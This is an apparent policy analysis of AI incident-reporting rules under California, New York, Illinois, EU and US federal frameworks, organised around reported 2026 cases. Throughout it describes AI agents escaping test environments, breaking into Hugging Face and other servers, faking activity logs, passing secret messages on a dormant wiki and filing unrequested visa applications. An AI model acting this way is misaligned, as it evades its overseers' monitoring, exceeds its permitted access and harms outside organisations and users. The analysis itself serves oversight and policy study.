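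OpenAI made this announcement six days after emailing Services Australia, but the six incidents in it did not include the Medicare breach. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave the breach out, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and was still dealing with it. Still, readers could easily have thought the announcement covered the worst of what OpenAI had found since July.

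Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standards for disclosure. Since the deadlines are voluntary, OpenAI can change or drop them at any time.

OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying it should have handled its response better and offering to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify and disclose such incidents. It had already tightened network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach, according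 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

A less noticed change at OpenAI may speed up future warnings more than the apology or the deadlines. When its monitors raise an alert of the highest severity, the staff on call must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, the staff on call let a test continue after tracing a real alert to the agents. The new rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had given that alert the highest severity rating.

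Anthropic published its report on the visa applications and the police tip on October 9. The report also covers cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach data that its owners charge for. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This should prevent similar incidents in those tests for now, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because many of the tasks customers give these models require the internet. The change does not commit Anthropic to a deadline for disclosing future incidents. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

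### How many incidents there were

The incidents with names and dates are a tiny fraction of those that developers are examining. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on September 26, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, citing anonymous sources who expected the number to grow.

Mills's sources counted occasions on which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round a restriction or trying to avoid a monitor. The count includes both failed and successful attempts, in real-world use and in internal tests. In some of those tests, the company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the company. The total is easy to misread because a failed attempt to escape from a test designed to tempt the model could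 count as much as a break-in at a health agency.

Developers run so many tests that even rare misbehaviour produces large numbers of incidents. In an adversarial experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs when it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a developer would need about 670,000 runs to record 10,000 attempts. Mills's sources said companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a total in the tens of thousands is plausible even if models' behaviour has not changed dramatically.

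Narrower definitions give far smaller numbers. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. It grouped the six into three incidents because four of them affected the same organisation. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The July rate is a better guide to the risk because it leaves out runs in which Claude could not reach the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts may have come from settings where a break-in was impossible, so a rate based on them could understate the risk.

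The small confirmed totals may still be too low. In the same week as Mills's article, it emerged that OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had tried to hack other websites, including US government sites. Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". A government would have trouble finding the few cases that mattered if it received all of the tens of thousands, but if it waited for developers to confirm serious harm, it would not have heard about the Medicare incident until September.

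## Which events count as reportable

California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but state officials concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. Each definition depends on different facts, so the same event can be reportable in the EU, open to dispute in California and a clear example of what US federal agencies call a control incident.

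### Critical safety incidents in US state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. All of them involve a frontier model, meaning one above the law's computing threshold:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies the model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
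3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

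These thresholds leave gaps. Suppose a customer uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and kills 30 people. Nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, the model didn't deceive its developer, and the death toll is below 50. Read literally, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the attack. It also would not require a report if foreign spies copied a leading model's weights, unless someone was hurt as a result.

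Of the four types of incident that SB 53 covers, only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The law does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", so developers have to interpret both terms themselves.

SB 53's section on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, which covers foundation models of any size and includes theft of weights that damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not change what a developer must report.

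The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's four kinds of reportable event almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed the New York text, an amendment to the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

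The three laws differ in how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before the reporting deadline starts to run. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. In Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and New York uses the same test alongside a formal determination. A developer in Illinois or New York would find it harder to justify waiting until the end of its investigation, as OpenAI did for four weeks in the Medicare case. But the stricter test applies only to the same narrow set of events.

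### California's conclusion on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026. That is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, because although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, nobody was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

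There is a stronger case that the deception provision applies. METR investigators found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for evading monitoring. OpenAI probably couldn't rely on the exception for evaluations, because it was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. The statute applies that exception only to deception, although Mission Local describes the law in general as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

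The outcome therefore depends on whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents that can secretly coordinate an attack on one company might be able to attack a power grid, which would support reporting the episode. But these agents were trying to steal test answers, and their success is weak evidence that they would cause a catastrophe. SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

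Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Cal OES later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The statute doesn't cover them all, but this incident may still have met the deception test. Developers first judge for themselves whether an event is reportable, so officials can't assume that nothing reportable has happened just because they have received no reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

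### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
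- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU definition, an incident is reportable if a model leads, even indirectly, to a single death, so a developer would have a much stronger reason to report the nerve agent attack to the EU than to California. But the EU definition does not cover a model that deceives its developer without causing any of the listed harms.

The Act uses the definition for two duties, one for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and the other for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on the definition covers only the first duty. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it interfered with them significantly and on a large scale. Officials would judge damage to property by its economic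 impact, its permanence and the property's cultural significance. Frontier developers can use the draft as a guide, but the Commission did not write it for them.

Besides the four harms, the EU's voluntary code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta note.

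Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty, according to Fischer and Presta, is that the break-in did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The case for reporting it therefore depends heavily on the addition of cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable events.

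The code might not cover some other incidents. OpenAI has signed it but Meta has not, so if Meta's agents broke into a similar company, only the Act itself and the non-binding guidelines would apply. If any developer's agent caused trouble without hacking, for instance by sending thousands of false complaints to a public authority, the cybersecurity category would probably not cover it.

The Act may not apply to unreleased models. A developer's duty to report begins once a model is on the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. This exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test, MLex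 (2026) reported. OpenAI could argue that it never chose to run a real-world test, while Hugging Face could reply that the test reached real servers regardless of OpenAI's intent.

OpenAI's filings leave it unclear which incidents must be reported. The company sent the AI Office a report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki, even though the agents stole nothing and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. Yet when the Commission spoke to Euractiv in September, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A company may file a report out of caution, so the wiki report is weak evidence that the law required one.

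### Control incidents and near misses in federal guidance

Three US agencies published a much wider definition in October 2026, as part of a set of voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST (the US standards agency), NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI.

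A control incident can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The limits on the model can be implicit. In the case of the false police tip, Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out using ordinary forms, but its staff would have taken for granted that the model shouldn't invent evidence in a murder case.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. They do the same if someone deliberately trained a hidden trigger into the model. In both cases, investigators should look for the attacker before looking for a tendency the model acquired in ordinary training.

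The agencies gave no precise test for "significant". They expect severity to depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and they list severity scores as future work. Until those scores exist, two developers could disagree about whether the same log shows an incident.

The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a working password for another company's server, but a monitor stops it before it logs in.

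NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the role of the AI system. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or information. Stealing a model's weights is a cybersecurity incident because the model is the target. An agent that moves money without permission is the source of a control incident, even if it had legitimate access to the account and no hacking took place.

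An event can belong to both types. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the agents were the source and the servers were the target. The distinction is useful because the two companies held different evidence. Hugging Face had the traces of the intrusion, and OpenAI had the agents' records. State law includes both types: theft of weights, where the model is the target, and loss of control, where it is the source.

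These terms may still change. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report considers attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The wider federal definition could have produced a much earlier warning. The agents' unauthorized internet use in late May, some six weeks before they reached Hugging Face, was probably already a control incident and at least a near miss. It would not have been reportable under SB 53. However, the federal definition would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognized that what they saw was significant.

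### Two cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the Hugging Face break-in and to the incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live State Department website. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force at the time, so the table's answers under those laws are hypothetical.

| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
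| SB 53: theft of or tampering with weights | No, nobody was hurt | No, the weights were not involved |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the damage was too small | No |
| SB 53: loss of control | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguable, because the agents faked logs | No reported deception |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Same answers as SB 53 | Same answers as SB 53 |
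| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Doubtful, unless the harm to property was serious | Probably not |
| EU code and Commission guidelines | Yes, if the duty covers an unreleased model | Probably not, since there was no break-in |
| Federal control incident | Yes | Probably, if the filings were "significant" |
| Federal control near miss | No, it was a full incident | Possibly, if the filings were not "significant" |
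| Existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident | Yes | Arguable |

Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident, because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment but entered a real government process. The main argument against this is that the department processed none of the applications. But the model entered the real process 20 times, which suggests a more serious failure of control than one form would.

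The last row is arguable because the existing federal definition covers violations of a system's acceptable-use policies as well as hacking. Filing visa applications for people who had not asked for them may well have been such a violation. An official who received a report under that definition would learn that someone had misused a website, but not necessarily that a model had ignored its instructions.

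### Facts that would change the outcome

Small changes to the facts would change many of these answers. Suppose OpenAI's agents had disabled a hospital's computers instead of entering Hugging Face's, and a patient had died. The event would be reportable in California as a loss of control that caused a death, and it would meet the EU's definition if the Act covered the model. The agents' training, instructions and most of their actions could still have been the same. Injury is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent's behaviour was, because whether anyone gets hurt depends partly on which systems the agent reaches.

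Whether an incident happened during testing or internal use matters much less under US state laws than in the EU. The state laws apply even to models that a developer uses only internally, and their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. In the EU, an incident during testing or internal use may fall outside the Act altogether. A developer could not use the exemption for research and testing if its model broke into a company the day after release, but it might be able to if the same break-in, with the same harm to the company, happened a week earlier.

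Deception matters under only some of the definitions. If the visa model had also falsely written in its log that it had used the practice form, Anthropic would have had more reason to worry, because it could no longer have trusted the model's account of its own work. Under the federal guidance, the false entry would strengthen the case for calling the event a control incident. It would probably not be enough in California, since a false entry about a visa form hardly demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, and it would make no difference under the EU's definition.

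None of the laws requires developers to report near misses. If Hugging Face had blocked OpenAI's agents at the first attempt, the episode would have been just as informative about the agents, but it would have been much harder to argue that the EU's rules covered it.

### Why drafters chose narrow definitions

SB 53 originally defined reportable events more broadly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if it hurt no one. They would also have had to report any loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and deception even without a link to catastrophic risk. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the faked logs.

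By September 2025, lawmakers had limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee's later analysis lists this among many changes made "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. But lawmakers also broadened what counts by lowering one threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

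The final text is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. A reader of that summary would reasonably expect the Hugging Face break-in to count. Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

In New York, Hochul's stated objection to the original RAISE Act was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies need to know what the law requires of them, and a death is easy to recognise, but a definition can be specific without being narrow. For example, "any theft of a model's weights" is easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic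 risk", and it covers more events.

The other reason for a narrow definition is to limit the number of reports. Taylor Wessing explains that the EU's draft guidance sets a high threshold for fundamental rights to prevent a flood of them. The concern is realistic, given that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents in September. If developers reported 20,000 of these, most of the reports would describe failed attempts in tests, and spending one hour on each would occupy about 11 officials full-time for a year.

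A narrow definition avoids that problem, but officials may hear nothing until somebody has been hurt. This fits poorly with one of SB 53's stated purposes, to help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The federal definition suits that purpose better because it covers dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused injury. But developers must judge what is significant, and a company that fears bad publicity has a reason to treat few events as significant.

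Pressure to change the definitions has grown since the summer. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened, and EU lawmakers are debating whether the AI Act should cover risks from models that are still being tested. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's annual review, first due by January 1, 2027, covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It need not consider the definition of a reportable incident, which only the legislature can change.

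## How reports are filed under state and EU law

A developer that decides an incident is reportable has much more to do in the EU than in the United States. California requires four pieces of information and gives the office that receives them little power to ask for more. The EU expects a series of reports ending with an analysis of the cause, and its officials can fine a developer for incomplete answers. Every deadline depends on when the developer knew about the incident, and that timing is easy to dispute.

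### California

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must contain:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

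If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police force or public safety agency instead of Cal OES. For example, if an AI agent took control of equipment at a chemical plant, local emergency services would need the warning more than Cal OES would.

The ordinary report can be very short. If OpenAI had decided that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable because its agents had faked their logs, it could have given the dates, cited the deception clause, described the attack in a paragraph and confirmed that the models were in internal use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would need to know to judge how worrying the break-in was, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives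 the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The law requires none of this information. OpenAI also would not have had to mention the training run that rewarded an agent for breaking into a testing interface.

A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand documents or question staff. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has broader powers under other laws. Mission Local reported that he has announced an investigation into the break-in.

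Cal OES does not make incident reports public, because they are exempt from California's public records law. It can share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets.

Large developers must submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell the office in writing. The clause that lets officials share incident reports does not mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions on sharing confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information that matters to national security. An official who read in a summary that a model had begun to deceive its testers, but not in a way that counted as a reportable incident, might have no clear authority to tell anyone in the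 federal government.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the governor and the legislature with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. For example, anyone who followed the news in July would recognise OpenAI from a mention of agents that broke into a company hosting AI models. Officials may therefore have to leave out the details most useful to other developers.

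No report to Cal OES is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the office has received none, because reports are confidential and neither the developer nor the state has to announce them. Still, the law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that there may have been nothing to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when lawmakers passed it. The first annual report should at least show whether Cal OES has reviewed any incidents.

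Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. For a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.05% of a year's sales. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring it.

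California may eventually accept federal reporting in place of state reporting. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and violating that standard would count as violating California's law.

### New York and Illinois

From January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and Illinois. California allows 15 days. Because the three states define these incidents in nearly the same way, a developer that has to report in one will usually have to report in all of them. Developers will probably write their first report to meet the 72-hour deadline, and Cal OES may get a copy well before California's deadline.

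New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already requires those companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so its staff should be used to notices that arrive before anyone knows the cause. The department can adopt rules to carry out the law, which may allow it to require more detail. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

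A state agency will also receive the information in Illinois. Arnold and Llerena worry that assessments of internal use could end up "locked away" there and be of little help to the federal officials who handle national security threats.

The state laws require just as little detail in an incident report. Arnold and Llerena describe the requirement as little more than the date and a brief summary. They suggest that a law could let a developer send a simple notice while it is still containing the problem, then require a thorough report afterwards. The short state reports would work well as that first notice, but the laws don't require a thorough follow-up.

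### The EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. They must report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and include possible corrective measures. Reports are due "without undue delay", but the Act does not set a deadline in days.

The deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the voluntary code of practice. They run from the time the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm:

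- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a break-in. Fast reporting matters for break-ins because attackers can use the same weakness again within hours, and for a failing power grid because it may endanger many people at once. A death may also take longer to connect to a model. For instance, if a person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, the developer may learn of it from the family's lawyer months later.

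The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to officials. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

By then, the developer must also supply a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, any safety measures that failed and other factors that contributed to the model's behaviour. This analysis is the part of the procedure most likely to bring training methods to a government's attention. If OpenAI had written one for the Hugging Face break-in, it would have been hard to justify leaving out its finding that training had reinforced similar cheating. The developer must also report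 any connected patterns it noticed while monitoring the model, which can include data on near misses. A near miss may therefore have to appear in the report on a later incident, even though it doesn't require a report of its own.

In November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports. It made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal. This should make lawyers less reluctant to file early, but a developer can still be fined if the facts in its report show that it broke the law.

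A developer that hasn't signed the code has no fixed deadline and must only report without "undue delay". Officials could still use the code's deadlines as a guide to how quickly a competent developer can report. Even for a signatory, the AI Office would have to base a fine on the Act, because the code is voluntary.

The maximum fine is the same as for a missing training summary. For the developer with $2 billion in revenue, 3% of annual turnover would be $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for one violation. The 7% maximum given in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to these duties.

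The EU procedure also has gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that the procedure doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, and doesn't require an independent investigation. Without one, officials have to decide whether to believe the developer's analysis of its own failure.

### One incident under every deadline

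Suppose an agent running on a released model escapes its operator's control in early 2027. It breaks into a European manufacturer's network and starts a machine that injures a worker. All three states would treat this as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. In the EU, it would be a serious cybersecurity breach and perhaps also serious harm to health, in which case the shorter deadline would apply.

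The developer's security team confirms at 9:00 on Monday, February 1, that its model was responsible. A monitor had flagged the agent's connection to the manufacturer at 15:00 on Thursday, January 28, and an engineer had noted that it looked like a break-in. The company's lawyers would prefer to count the deadlines from 9:00 on Wednesday, February 10, when the investigation ends. The table gives the deadlines for each starting point, including those for other kinds of harm.

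| Deadline | From the alert, Thursday, January 28, 15:00 | From confirmation, Monday, February 1, 9:00 | From the end of the investigation, Wednesday, February 10, 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger: 24 hours | Friday, January 29, 15:00 | Tuesday, February 2, 9:00 | Thursday, February 11, 9:00 |
| EU, critical infrastructure: 2 days | Saturday, January 30 | Wednesday, February 3 | Friday, February 12 |
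| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | Sunday, January 31, 15:00 | Thursday, February 4, 9:00 | Saturday, February 13, 9:00 |
| **EU, cybersecurity breach: 5 days** | **Tuesday, February 2** | **Saturday, February 6** | **Monday, February 15** |
| EU, death: 10 days | Sunday, February 7 | Thursday, February 11 | Saturday, February 20 |
| EU, other serious harm: 15 days | Friday, February 12 | Tuesday, February 16 | Thursday, February 25 |
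| California, ordinary report: 15 days | Friday, February 12 | Tuesday, February 16 | Thursday, February 25 |

If the clock starts on February 1, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, to the AI Office by Saturday, and to California by the Tuesday of the third week. Under EU legislation, a deadline that falls on a Saturday generally moves to the next working day, but it is unclear whether that rule covers a voluntary code, so a careful developer would file with the AI Office on Friday.

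If the developer files with the AI Office on Saturday, February 6, and the incident is still unresolved, the first update is due by March 6. If it resolves the incident on March 15, the final report is due by May 14. California would require nothing after the original report.

When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. A developer that counts from the alert must file in California by February 12, while one that counts from the end of its investigation has until February 13 to file in New York. California's report would be due first, even though California allows more time. But if New York officials decided that the engineer's note on Thursday showed a reasonable belief, New York's deadline would have expired on Sunday afternoon, before the security team had confirmed anything.

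The wording of the laws affects who would win this argument. In New York and Illinois, the "reasonable belief" test would probably rule out February 10. In California, the developer could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until it understood one. Under the EU code, the developer must be aware of its own model's involvement, so an alert about unexplained network traffic might not be enough, but the engineer's note probably would be. Under a similar rule for data breaches, European data protection authorities consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. The AI Office could adopt the same test, which would make February 1 the most likely date.

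On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity on its network to the Hugging Face break-in, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25. The Next Web reported that OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May, but that would not have started the deadline for a break-in that happened in July. The May escape would have needed its own report, and none of these laws clearly required one.

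### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but neither side has disclosed when. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31. This suggests the Commission did not have to wait for OpenAI's full public account in late August, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline.

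The legal status of what OpenAI sent is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on October 14, reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. If the disclosure was voluntary, the office may have judged only that it needed more facts, a milder criticism than finding that a compulsory report broke the rules.

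The requests to the two companies covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered. On the same day as the Euronews report, Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules, though she did not name the companies. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office, that the office's first requests concerned security, among other topics. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials wanted to know whether developers ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of.

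The panel's members then helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 25) gives the fullest official account of these questions. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

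The request for every instance is the most important of these because, unlike an incident report, it also covers events the developer decided not to report. OpenAI's answer could reveal failed escapes and near misses that no law required it to report. An incomplete answer would be risky, because the Commission can fine a company for misleading it even if the original incident turns out not to have been reportable.

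OpenAI can challenge the investigation under the Act's exemption for research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as having been put into service. An anonymous Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the break-in affected customers in the EU.

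The Commission's position makes practical sense, because Hugging Face's customers suffered the same harm whether or not OpenAI had started to sell the model. But affecting the market is not the same as placing a model on it, and a court may decide that lawmakers need to close the gap. Arnold and Llerena point out that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's argument may not cover the whole attack. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the AI Office would have a stronger basis for investigating that part of the incident, although OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the commercial version's safeguards.

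OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing, because the break-in happened in July and the Commission's power to impose fines began on August 2. Officials may find it easier to punish a poor answer to an autumn request than a late report in July.

OpenAI also reported an incident on a German wiki to the European Commission. For two months, its agents had used the dormant site to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. According to TNW, Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks by then. The Commission confirmed receiving a report but refused to say when, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the researchers exposed it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise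 about the measures a company planned to take.

The AI Office has not announced a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the office was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin in December or be delayed until January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). According to Lawfare, if the replies are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself and appoint experts from the Scientific Panel to help. It can also do so if the panel sends it a formal alert about a systemic risk, even if neither company has reported another incident.

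## How the US federal government is alerted

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's duty to report serious incidents. Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models, and the federal duty to report large training runs, which has lapsed, came from an executive order. Existing federal rules on reporting cyberattacks mostly apply to the victim. For example, a 2022 law instructs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks within 72 hours. If a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company might have to report it, but the developer would not. However, victims are poorly placed to report attacks because they may not notice them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed Claude in its systems.

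Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Instead of a statute, the government has voluntary arrangements and one demand whose legal force is uncertain. Most of these are only weeks old.

| Arrangement | Date | What it should bring the government | Consequence of keeping quiet |
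|---|---|---|---|
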